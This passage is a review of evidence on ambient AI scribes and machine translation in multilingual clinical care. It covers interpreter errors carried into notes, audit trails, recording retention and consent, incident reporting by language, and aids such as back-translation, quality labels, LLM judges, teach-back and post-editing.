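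There is little evidence on how well scribes handle several languages. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the summaries were worse for patients who switched languages during the consultation. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, describe visits of around two minutes in which relatives speak for the patient and people mix languages within a sentence. They interviewed four organisations that build or deploy scribes in India. Each used its own private tests, so a hospital cannot compare the products. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six evaluations of scribes in real clinics, and none reported results by patients' language.

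### Twenty planted errors

Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, ran what they believe is the first test of how AI scribes handle an interpreter's mistakes. They scripted five visits in Spanish and English and planted 20 interpreter errors modelled on earlier studies. Half of the errors changed what the patient or a child's caregiver had said, and the rest changed what the clinician had said. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted the parts.

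The researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes in August 2025. Scribe A explicitly supported Spanish, and scribe B used GPT-4o. Two investigators checked whether each planted error had reached the note and agreed in 39 of 40 cases. The "stricter count" in the table leaves out borderline cases.

| Interpreter errors | Planted | In scribe A's notes | In scribe B's notes | Stricter count: A | Stricter count: B |
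|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| In the patient's speech | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| In the clinician's speech | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Omissions | 9 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Substitutions | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Additions | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A scribe that followed only the English would repeat every error the interpreter made when translating the patient's words into English, and none of the errors in the interpreter's Spanish. Scribe B came close to this pattern. Scribe A did not always follow the English. Its notes included a child's wheezing in one visit and the yellow crust on a rash in another, both of which the interpreter had left out. Rabotin and colleagues think that training mostly on English data may contribute to the pattern but cannot explain every case.

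Recovering the wheeze made the draft note more accurate, but it also added a symptom that the clinician had not heard about during the visit. A careful clinician might go back and ask about it, but another might take it for a hallucination and delete it.

The borderline cases involve symptoms that the notes wrongly ruled out. In one, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about bright red blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had denied both symptoms. In the other, a patient reported not hearing well, the interpreter left this out, and scribe A wrote that there were "no other hearing problems". Rabotin and colleagues counted these as repeated interpreter errors because the omission was associated with a false finding in the note. It would also be reasonable to count them as the scribe's own errors, which gives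 the stricter count. Either way, the next doctor would wrongly believe the patient had answered a question about black stools.

With only 20 errors, the percentages are very uncertain. The researchers chose the errors rather than sampling interpreters' mistakes at random, and the same three people acted every scene. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%. The results also include no matching visits with correct interpreting. Scribes often leave things out, so some of the "repeated" omissions might have occurred even with a perfect interpreter.

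AI-written notes often contain errors even without an interpreter. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 British and American consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026 and partly in June. AI reviewers confirmed at least one error in 31% of the 565 notes, and two clinicians who checked samples agreed with nearly all the findings they saw. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. In a sample of the notes, it ranged from 28% to 97% under different standards. A hospital therefore cannot subtract the 31% from Rabotin and colleagues' figures to find how much harm interpreting adds.

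### A correct note and a misinformed patient

One of the scripted visits included the Tylenol mistake from the 2005 California recordings, in which the clinician said to take two tablets every six hours and the interpreter said every four. Both scribes wrote "every six hours", so by the study's measure neither repeated the error.

The patient would still have gone home with the wrong dose. If they later came back with liver damage, the notes would show correct advice, and staff might well conclude that the patient had ignored it. A note containing the interpreter's "four" would have recorded the clinician's words less accurately, but it could have prompted the clinician to phone the patient.

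In another visit, the clinician prescribed a stronger steroid cream and said not to use it for more than 10 days. The interpreter mentioned the cream but not the limit. Scribe B's note includes the limit, so it is the better account of what the clinician said, but a colleague who reads it will assume that the patient knows when to stop. Scribe A left the limit out, and a colleague who reads that note may notice this and give the patient one. Neither note shows that the patient heard different instructions from those the clinician gave.

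Software that recognised both languages could compare the two versions of each instruction and warn the clinician when a number, drug name or time limit differed. The warning would be most useful before the patient left. The software would have to ignore the many harmless differences between a sentence and its interpretation. Rabotin and colleagues did not test such a feature.

### Finding the step that failed

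Suppose a patient uses a steroid cream for six weeks and damages their skin, and the note gives no time limit on its use. The clinician may never have mentioned one. The speech recogniser may have missed it, the language model may have left it out, or the clinician may have deleted it while editing. The final note would look the same in all four cases. Separately, the interpreter may have failed to pass the limit on to the patient.

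Rabotin and colleagues examined only the final notes, so they could not tell whether a scribe had failed to recognise the Spanish or had recognised it and then discarded it in favour of the interpreter's English. A saved transcript could have shown which fault occurred, and therefore whether the scribe needed better speech recognition or different instructions for its language model.

Traceability means being able to tell from records which step introduced an error and who approved the result. The table shows a minimum record for a note or translation, using the steroid cream as the example.

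| Record | Question it answers | In the steroid case |
|---|---|---|
| Source audio or text | What did each person say or write? | Did the clinician give the limit? |
| Transcript, by speaker and language | What did the software recognise, and whose words did it think they were? | Does "10 days" appear in it? |
| Model and version | Which software did this, and which other patients' notes did it write? | Did other notes lose time limits after an update? |
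| Instructions and glossary | What did the hospital or vendor tell the software to do? | Did the note template ask for the length of treatment? |
| Raw output | What did the software write before anyone changed it? | Was the limit in the draft? |
| Edits | Who changed what, and when? | Did the clinician delete it? |
| Reviewer and qualification | Who approved the result, and could they read both languages? | Did anyone who knows Spanish check the instructions? |
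| What the patient received | What did the patient hear or read? | Did the interpreter, or the printed sheet, include the limit? |

The last two rows matter most when there is a language barrier. When a clinician who knows no Spanish signs, they approve only the English text. In both cases above, the recording of the interpreter's Spanish is the only direct evidence of what the patient heard.

Tracing an error also requires the audio, because speech recognition handles short replies as badly in AI note-taking as in machine interpreting. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) reviews research in which Google's and Amazon's systems misrecognised more than 90% of sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". Someone reading the transcript might think the patient never answered.

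Some products already provide parts of this trail. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) mention in *Beyond human ears* that Amazon's HealthScribe links its notes to passages in the transcript. For an interpreted visit, the link's usefulness depends on the quality of the transcript. If the software recognised no Spanish, the link leads back to the interpreter's English.

Saving AI drafts lets researchers study what clinicians change in them. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared 71,173 sections of AI drafts with the final versions to see when clinicians replaced patients' everyday words with medical terms. A hospital could use the same method to check whether clinicians correct drafts from interpreted visits more or less often than drafts from other visits.

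Version numbers are harder to get. Fox and colleagues could not get them for any of the three AI scribes they tested and had to identify the notes by date. Without version numbers, a hospital that finds a bad note cannot tell how many other notes came from the same version.

### Keeping the record reliable

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single log for events that organisations now scatter across vendor documents, settings and emails. In one hypothetical example, a hospital introduces an AI note-writing assistant and finds several months later that many patients whose notes the assistant drafted had late follow-up of abnormal test results. To investigate, the hospital needs to know which version and instructions were in use, how often clinicians accepted drafts with few changes, and who approved the wider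 rollout. The proposed log therefore covers people's decisions and their reasons as well as technical events.

It also makes tampering visible. Each entry carries a hash, a short code that software computes from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash before it, and H is a function that gives a completely different code if the input changes even slightly. If someone changes "every 4 hours" to "every 6 hours" in an old entry, its hash no longer matches. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or an outside time-stamping service.

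A hash shows that nobody has changed an entry, but the entry may have been wrong when it was written. Ojewale and colleagues also stress that a trail shows the order of events, not their cause. If missing time limits became more common after an update, somebody would still have to compare the notes and rule out other explanations, such as a new interpreting service. Ojewale and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a small open-source program, which is evidence that such a log is easy to build but not that it helps a hospital find errors.

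### Privacy, consent and storage

Keeping recordings puts people's privacy at risk. A recording captures asides that a clinician would never write down, and *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that it also includes facts about relatives and friends who never agreed to this. Vendors may want to use the recordings for other purposes. In November 2026, Van Alstin reported in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* on a class action accusing Dayton Children's Hospital of letting its scribe vendor take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products.

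Retention periods vary widely. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot stores them for up to 90 days, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* UCSF Health tells patients that it deletes recordings within 30 days. Commure's *Data retention policy* lists six years for audio, transcripts and notes. By the time the patient who used the steroid cream for six weeks came back, UCLA and UCSF would have deleted the only evidence of what the interpreter said.

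Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, suggest a compromise in which the hospital keeps the audio under restricted access until the clinician has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period of quality checks, and then deletes it permanently. The hospital would keep transcripts without patients' names for later audits. In an interpreted visit, though, the clinician cannot validate the Spanish half, so their approval should not trigger deletion. It would be safer to keep the audio until a bilingual reviewer has had the chance to check the visit.

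Ojewale and colleagues offer another partial solution, a log that holds only hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to the full records in a more secure store. This limits who can read a conversation, but once the hospital deletes the recording, no one can use the hash to recover what was said.

Storing the audio is cheap. At 32 kilobits per second, which is enough for clear speech, a 20-minute visit takes up 4.8 megabytes and 100,000 visits take up 480 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. Protecting the files and controlling access to them costs more.

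Hospitals also have a legal reason to delete. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* warns of legal exposure if a court obtains a transcript that differs from the final note. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn, a lawyer at the firm, similarly warns about keeping too much. His colleague Shah would keep reviewed content in the medical record and manage drafts and system logs separately, which would keep the note readable and still preserve a way to trace errors. Deleting everything early would protect the hospital by destroying evidence an injured patient would need, such as a record that has "four" where the note has "six".

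Patients may not be able to get the recording even while it exists. A Washington judge ruled in 2026 that exam-room audio serves administrative purposes and that patients have no right to it, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. For a patient who cannot read the English note, the audio may be the only part of the record they could check themselves.

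Consent to recording needs care because several people are speaking. UC San Diego Health asks patients for written consent once a year and everyone in the exam room for spoken consent at each visit, according to ArcaMax. That would include an interpreter in the room, and a hospital should also ask one who joins by phone. Someone has to interpret the request before the recording starts. If an app does this, it must process the patient's voice before the clinician knows whether the patient agrees to be recorded. Misrai and colleagues recommend consent materials that patients can understand, interpreter support, and no recording where valid consent is impracticable. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on a suit claiming that health-care providers' use of AI breaks Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

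A log that nobody reads has all these drawbacks and few of the benefits. Misrai and colleagues propose that a group independent of the clinicians' managers review a random sample weighted by clinical risk, plus every case of certain predefined types. For interpreted visits, the group would need people who know both languages. If 2% of visits contained a serious language error, a random sample of 100 would include at least one such visit about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Reviewing 100 visits at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours of bilingual work, and a hospital would need a separate sample for each language to compare them.

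### Incident reports by language

Many errors will come to light through a complaint or a return visit, not an audit. Hospitals then need incident reports that identify language as a possible cause, but existing reports often don't. *Beyond the report* draws on 400 incident reports and interviews with 14 clinicians in maternity services. Staff recognised the risks of poor communication with patients who spoke no English but recorded these risks inconsistently, partly because they were unsure how to report them. An anaesthetist thought incidents involving these patients might be underreported because communication was so difficult.

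Basic facts about interpreting are often missing from patient records too. The review *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* cites an Australian study of 78 emergency visits by 34 patients with limited English, in which staff had documented an interpreter for only one visit. Interpreters may have been present at others, but an investigator could not tell from the file.

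To compare safety across languages, a hospital has to divide the number of incidents in each language by the number of visits in that language. For example, five incidents in 500 Somali visits would be a rate of 1%, four times the rate of 50 incidents in 20,000 English visits. *Patient Safety Events Among People from Ethnic Minority Backgrounds* examined 212 records with at least one safety event from four Australian cancer services. At one service, 79% of these patients preferred a language other than English, while at the other three most preferred English. The first service may have been more dangerous for patients who preferred other languages, or it may have treated more of them, and incident counts alone can't show which.

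Uneven reporting can distort even these rates. If Somali speakers cannot read the complaint form, their language may appear to be the safest. *Cancer care disparities among patients with limited English proficiency* recommends training interpreters and other staff to report incidents and near misses. Interpreters may be the only people in the room who can tell that a machine translation is wrong. The paper also points to the Spanish-language reporting tools of MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's safety reporting program.

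Briva-Iglesias calls for multilingual incident reporting, audit trails and version control, which work best together. An incident form could record the patient's language and dialect, who or what interpreted, and a reference number for the stored trace. If a patient reported taking Tylenol every four hours, an investigator could find the recording, hear the interpreter say "cuatro", and search for other visits with the same interpreter or app.

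## How clinicians can check a language they do not read

An interpreter can report errors in a machine translation, but often no interpreter is present. A doctor who knows no Vietnamese may still have to approve a discharge sheet translated into Vietnamese. Unless the doctor has some way to tell a good translation from a bad one, their approval only records who signed the sheet and cannot catch an error.

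Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested how people handle machine translations without help. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to retrace the steps of a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something. The visitors saw four short Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched each message. Two translations contained errors. One translated the Spanish for stepping on letters and signs as "Write letters and signs of many languages", which pointed to a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

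Visitors who knew little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often when a translation error was misleading, but their confidence did not measurably fall. Those who knew no Spanish noticed nothing wrong with "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase." Xiao and colleagues conclude that people often relied on bad translations because they had no method for judging them, rather than because they believed them. Visitors compared the two texts more often after losing points, but this didn't help those who knew little Spanish. Clinicians seldom get a similar prompt to check, because the patient has gone home by the time an error matters.

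### Automatic quality scores

Quality estimation automatically scores a translation without a human translation to compare it with. A model takes the source sentence and its translation and predicts the score a human rater would give. Developers train it on translations that people have already scored or corrected. The clinician sees either the score or a label based on it.

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) gave physicians a label describing the quality of each translated sentence. A 2021 version of the COMET system scored each sentence between −1 and 1. A translation that scored above 0.101 was labelled as consistent with the source, one between 0.072 and 0.101 as retaining most of the meaning, and one below 0.072 as missing significant parts. The middle band is only 0.029 wide, so a small change in score could move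 a sentence from the best label to the worst. The researchers chose these cut-offs using 125 sentences judged by one bilingual physician.

One sentence in the experiment told a patient that orthopaedic surgeons had drained their knee. Bilingual physicians rated the Chinese translation as high-risk, but it was labelled as retaining most of the meaning. A model that predicts overall quality may lower its score only slightly for one wrong word in an otherwise good sentence. The label also doesn't show which word is wrong.

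### Translating the text back

Back-translation means translating the output back into the source language and comparing the result with the original. For example, a clinician who wrote in English can paste the Spanish translation into translation software and check whether the English it produces differs from the original. Many people already do this, since it takes one click.

The return translation can also be wrong. The table shows what could happen to "Hold the warfarin", meaning stop taking it for now.

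| Spanish version | English on return | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Suspenda la warfarina* (correct) | Stop the warfarin | The clinician rightly releases it |
| *Suspenda la warfarina* (correct) | Fail the warfarin | The clinician withholds a good translation |
| *Mantenga la warfarina* (keep taking it) | Keep the warfarin | The clinician catches the error |
| *Mantenga la warfarina* (keep taking it) | Hold the warfarin | The clinician releases a reversed instruction |

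Both errors are plausible, because *suspender* can also mean to fail an exam and *mantener* can mean to keep or to hold. In the last row, the back-translation reverses the error and reproduces the clinician's original sentence. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on farm machinery manuals, cites early work in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" was translated back into perfect English.

Back-translation can also introduce an error that the translation does not contain, as in an example from Mehandru and colleagues' material. The original sentence told a patient that they had lost consciousness after staff placed an intravenous line. The Chinese translation marks the event as completed, but the back-translation put it in the present tense, as "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". A physician could easily blame the Chinese for this error.

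Clinicians need a check that works on single sentences. *INVAR-Agri* cites research in which round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences.

Anyaegbuna and colleagues found that using a different model to translate back into English made almost no difference to the average similarity to the original text. In 1,550 matched pairs, the average was 0.950 when the same model did both steps and 0.949 when a different one translated back. The concern with using the same model is that it could undo its own mistakes, and these averages don't rule that out, since a few reversed instructions could still have come back looking right.

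A higher similarity score doesn't necessarily mean a better translation. When the researchers translated professional translations back into English, the results scored between 0.92 and 0.94 for similarity to the original, below GPT-5.1's average of 0.957. The professionals' work was probably no worse. A translator who rephrases a sentence to sound natural may score lower than software that stays close to the English wording.

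The translation back into the original language should be a separate request, because an LLM that still has the original text in its context could copy it. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for translation by LLMs, separates the requests this way. A stronger but slower check is to have a professional translate the text back without seeing the original, as Feinberg and colleagues did when they tested Google Translate's voice app.

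### An experiment with 65 physicians

Mehandru and colleagues tested both aids with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from six real emergency department instructions into Chinese. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient.

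Every physician first judged all the sentences without help, then judged them again, 30 physicians with quality labels and 35 with back-translations. Three bilingual physicians had already decided which translations were adequate and how much clinical risk each carried.

The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA), which for *S* sentences is

CWA = (1/*S*) × Σ (±*c*/5)

Here *c* is the physician's confidence, with a plus sign for a correct decision and a minus sign for a wrong one. A correct decision scores 1 point at full confidence and 0.4 at a confidence of 2, while a wrong decision at full confidence scores −1.

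Quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6 (*p* = 0.03), apparently on a scale where 100 is perfect. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6. The final gap between the groups was large, at about 0.9 standard deviations. Some of that gap existed before either group had any help, so comparing the gains of 8.4 and 0.7 points is fairer.

For the most dangerous errors, however, physicians who saw a back-translation made the right decision more often than those who saw a quality label. For the sentence about the drained knee, 91% decided correctly with back-translation and 37% with the label. For a sentence about two antibiotics, the figures were 94% with back-translation and 53% with the label. The worst translation garbled a diagnosis of epilepsy and the name of a drug, and 97% decided correctly with back-translation, compared with 80% with the label. Neither aid worked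 well for a warning to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin, which 31% judged correctly with back-translation and 23% with the label.

Part of back-translation's advantage may have come from making physicians more cautious in general. A physician who refused every translation would catch every dangerous one, and clumsy English in a back-translation gives a reason to refuse. Physicians who saw back-translations did better on inadequate translations, but those who saw labels did better on adequate ones. A hospital that relied on back-translation would probably stop more errors but also hold back more good instructions.

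Everyone worked without help first, so some of the improvement with labels could have come from seeing the sentences a second time. That would not explain why the labels helped more than back-translation, because both groups worked in the same order. The translation software and the scoring model are several years old, and the study covered only Chinese.

### Relying on the label alone

Physicians were free to ignore the labels. Mehandru and colleagues' counts also show what would happen if a hospital released every sentence that received the top label and sent the rest to a reviewer who reads both languages.

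| Quality label | Sentences | Inadequate | Moderate or higher clinical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the source | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Retains most of the meaning | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Misses significant parts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The hospital would release 14 of the 28 sentences. Of those 14, four are inadequate and two carry a moderate clinical risk. The other seven of the nine risky sentences, including the only life-threatening one, would go to the reviewer. With so few sentences, the true share of risky sentences caught could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

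The researchers chose difficult sentences, and 32% of the translations carried at least a moderate risk. In the 2019 study of Google Translate, 8% of Chinese sentences had the potential for serious harm. If the label worked equally well at that rate, a hospital would hold back about 40 of every 100 sentences, including six of the eight risky ones. The other two would get through. Reviewers would mostly be reading harmless sentences and might become less attentive.

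If each sentence independently had a 60% chance of receiving the top label, a seven-sentence instruction would have about a 3% chance (0.6⁷) of passing with no sentence held back.

### Comparing answers

A clinician who compares a long English original with its back-translation can overlook a changed number. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a method that uses questions to draw attention to such details. An LLM breaks the original into simple facts, and a second model discards any that do not follow from the original. An LLM then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Different answers suggest a translation error.

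For the Tylenol instruction from the California recordings, one question might be "How often should the patient take the tablets?" If the answers were "every six hours" and "every four hours", the clinician would immediately see the problem, which a single quality score would not reveal.

Ki and colleagues tested the method on biomedical translations that professionals had marked for errors. In a simulation of deciding whether to accept each translation, 75.8% of the decisions based on the method were correct, compared with 68.9% for a score based on back-translation alone and 63.8% for the best quality estimation model. The simulation involved no people, so it measured how well the scores separated good translations from bad, but not what clinicians would do with the answers.

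The average score also differed only slightly between translations without a significant error (0.736) and those with a critical one (0.688). The method had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", which could matter when an instruction tells a patient how much pain means they should come back. It relies on back-translation, so it cannot find an error that the back-translation corrects. Ki and colleagues thought this unlikely with a good translation system, but the "hold" example shows how it could happen.

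### Whether warnings change decisions

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, found that seeing back-translations made people more confident in their translations but did not improve the translations.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested four aids for deciding whether a translation is safe to share. The 72 participants, who read English but little or no Spanish, judged 20 translated sentences about COVID-19 intended for a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half the translations were safe to share and half needed a bilingual check. Each participant decided first without help and then with one of the aids. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of decisions.

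| Aid | Flawed translations shared: before | After | Good translations withheld: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 53% | 46% | 27% | 25% |
| LLM explanation | 47% | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| Back-translation | 49% | 38% | 31% | 19% |
| Questions and answers | 46% | 31% | 22% | 15% |

Warnings changed decisions, but even with the best aid, people still shared nearly a third of the flawed translations. With back-translation, participants reversed 37 decisions to share a flawed translation and kept 52. In another 16 cases, they had rightly held back a flawed translation but decided to share it after seeing the back-translation.

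Error highlights helped least. The software coloured suspect words in the Spanish text, but the participants could not read Spanish, and one complained that the highlights did not explain what the words meant. The highlights slightly raised confidence-weighted accuracy but did not significantly improve the participants' decisions.

The LLM's explanations prevented many bad decisions, but they also led people to reject good translations. Participants rated the explanations as helpful as the question-and-answer table, even though the table led to better decisions. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor guide to how well an aid works. Similarly, the physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' study had more confidence in the quality labels (2.6 out of 5) than in back-translation (1.6), although back-translation exposed more of the dangerous errors.

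Members of the public judged these sentences, and most of the errors were artificial. Clinicians know which details matter medically and might do better with the same aids. But they also work under time pressure and see flawed translations far less often than in this test, where half were bad, so they could become less alert.

### LLMs as judges

Clinicians could ask an LLM to judge a translation instead of comparing texts themselves. This is faster and can cover every document, but *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that people may too readily trust one AI system's judgment of another.

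Judges did poorly in a recent test on radiology reports. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) used the translation service DeepL to translate 310 German reports into English on 27 January 2026. Radiologists rated 65% of the translations good or excellent, but some contained serious errors. DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung", a term for increased hardening of tissue, as "multiple sclerosis". An English-speaking doctor who could not read German would see a familiar diagnosis in a fluent report.

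All eight radiologists rated the same 30 reports, and for 18 of them, at least one radiologist found the translation poor or unusable. The researchers tested whether automatic methods, including quality estimation and two LLM judges (Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1), could pick out those 18. None of the methods was significantly better than chance at rating them as more suspect than the other 12.

The judges did better when the researchers counted only the eight reports that at least two radiologists had rated poor or unusable. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.79 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.77. Both estimates are very uncertain, with intervals from about 0.6 to 0.93 or higher. The radiologists hardly agreed with one another, so the judges may have failed partly because the ratings they had to predict were inconsistent.

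The radiologists agreed much more closely on which words to correct. Seibold and colleagues therefore trained a model on these corrections to predict which short passages needed editing. For passages that at least six of the eight radiologists had changed, the model scored 0.73 on the same measure. Such a tool could show a bilingual reviewer where to look first, but a clinician who knows no German still could not tell whether a marked passage was wrong.

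LLM judges also vary a great deal. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with downloadable weights on German clinical texts, though not on translations. The judges found between 13% and 90% of clinical errors, depending on the model and its instructions. The judge that found 90% agreed least with the experts overall, perhaps because it raised more false alarms.

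When the LLM judges chose the better of two discharge summaries, they reversed between 17% and 34% of their verdicts if the researchers swapped the order of the summaries. These reversals tended to favour the summary that a model had written. A hospital that used an LLM to compare a human translation with a machine one might get a similarly biased answer.

Judging translations is probably hardest in the languages where clinicians most need the help. *M-GATE* cites research in which LLM judges were inconsistent across languages, especially those with little training text. It therefore has the judge compare the original English text with an English back-translation. This makes the judge's task easier but reintroduces the problem that back-translation can hide errors.

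Taking a majority vote among several models might reduce the inconsistency. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used this method to judge translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the models also had access to a human translation, and a clinic with one would not need the machine version.

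### Asking the patient

The patient can read or hear the translation, so they are well placed to check it. In teach-back, the clinician asks the patient to repeat the plan in their own words and corrects any misunderstanding. Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, tested teach-back with patients leaving a Dutch emergency department.

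*Teach-back*, a systematic review, reports positive effects in 95% of studies, mostly compared with general patient education. The studies were of moderate quality, and most measured learning immediately afterwards, so it is less clear what patients remember a week later. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Hospitalization and Post-Discharge Needs* describes physicians using teach-back with a one-page summary in simple language. Before they did this, only 41% of patients fully understood the changes to their medicines. The physicians corrected misunderstandings on the spot, but the study did not record how many they found.

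These results show how well patients understand and remember, but not how often teach-back finds a translation error. The patient's answer also has to be translated, and if the same app does this, teach-back becomes another form of back-translation. Suppose the clinician says "Hold the warfarin" and the app tells the patient to keep taking it. The patient answers "Voy a mantener la warfarina" ("I'm going to keep taking the warfarin"). The app translates this as "I'm going to hold the warfarin," so the clinician thinks the patient has understood, and the patient keeps taking the drug.

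The error is easier to notice if the patient describes what they will do. The app is unlikely to turn "I'll take one pill tonight, as usual" back into an instruction to stop. It is better still if the patient can answer without words, by pointing to the tablets they will take that evening, drawing up a dose of syrup or showing the time of the next dose on a clock. The clinician can check these answers without knowing any Spanish.

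A phone interpreter would also provide an independent check, since they would hear the patient's own words. To check a written translation, the patient should read it and tell the interpreter what it says before anyone explains the plan aloud. Otherwise, the patient may repeat the spoken explanation instead of what is written.

Teach-back also checks only what the clinician thinks to ask about. According to *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, discharge conversations could leave out doses, reasons to return and follow-up even with a professional interpreter. Patients cannot repeat information they never received, so the clinician has to ask about each of these points by name, because a patient may simply nod at a general "Do you understand?"

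## Correction of machine translations by professional translators

Unlike the clinicians in those experiments, a professional translator can read both the original and the translation. In post-editing, a translator corrects a machine translation before anyone uses it. Researchers have measured how much time this saves in health care, but the best evidence on how many dangerous errors translators miss comes from other fields.

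### From draft to release

Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, describe a common hospital routine. A staff member requests a translation, and a translator writes it in the hospital's record system, from scratch or from a template. At some hospitals, a second translator reviews the text before the first finishes formatting and delivers it. With post-editing, software drafts the translation as soon as the request comes in, and the translator starts from that draft.

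Suppose the English is "Hold the warfarin until you see your PCP" and the machine translation into Spanish tells the patient to keep taking it. The translator compares the two sentences, corrects the verb, and checks a glossary for the hospital's preferred term for a primary care physician. If the next line gives a dose without a unit, the translator has to ask the clinician for the unit before releasing the text, because the line can't be translated correctly without it.

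Reading only the Spanish would be quicker and would catch nonsense such as "changes in poetry". But it would miss the warfarin error, which is in fluent Spanish, and any sentence the software left out.

Translators distinguish full post-editing, which should make the text as good as a human translation, from light post-editing, which makes it good enough to use. *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026) reports that industry guidelines often tell post-editors to leave the wording alone if the meaning is right. For a discharge sheet, a hospital might accept clumsy style, but the translator would still have to check the meaning of every sentence.

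### Six languages in Boston

Brewster and colleagues took 20 free-text instructions, averaging 75 words each, that physicians at Boston Children's Hospital had written for families during 2023. On 1 December 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o translate the instructions into six languages with a simple prompt. Linguists at a commercial translation company corrected these drafts, and other linguists at the same company translated the instructions from scratch.

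Forty-two people then rated GPT-4o's drafts, the corrected drafts and the professional translations from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which. They were 12 linguists from a different company, 16 bilingual clinicians and 14 bilingual family caregivers. Everyone scored meaning, risk of harm and overall quality, and the linguists also scored adequacy and fluency, as in the Seattle study.

Raters preferred the corrected machine translation 46.5% of the time and the professional translation 28.4%. Correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch.

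| Language | Minutes to correct GPT-4o's draft | Minutes to translate from scratch | Time saved | Overall quality of corrected version, compared with professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | 81% | Similar |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14% | Higher |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | 44% | Higher |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 | 61% | Similar |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | 81% | Similar |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | 45% | Higher |

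Correction improved quality most clearly in Armenian, where it raised GPT-4o's overall score from 2.4 to 3.9. The professional translations used for comparison scored only 3.6 in Armenian and 3.5 in Bengali.

Correcting the Armenian draft saved less than two minutes, and even that difference could be due to chance. A translator who has to rewrite most sentences saves little time by starting from a draft.

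The Somali results are more puzzling because GPT-4o's Somali was also among its worst output, yet the linguists corrected it in 3.9 minutes, about a third of the time Armenian took. The corrected Somali scored lower than the professional translation for adequacy and fluency, though its scores were still high. The two were similar on meaning, risk of harm and overall quality.

Perhaps whoever corrected the Somali changed too little. Brewster and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is inferred from the times and scores. The other languages partly fit it, because the corrected versions beat professional translation only in the three languages where correction saved the least time. With six languages, that exact split would occur by chance about once in 20 times. Alternatively, the Somali post-editor may have been fast, or the translator who worked from scratch may have been unusually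 good. Only two linguists scored Somali for adequacy and fluency, so the scores depend heavily on their personal standards.

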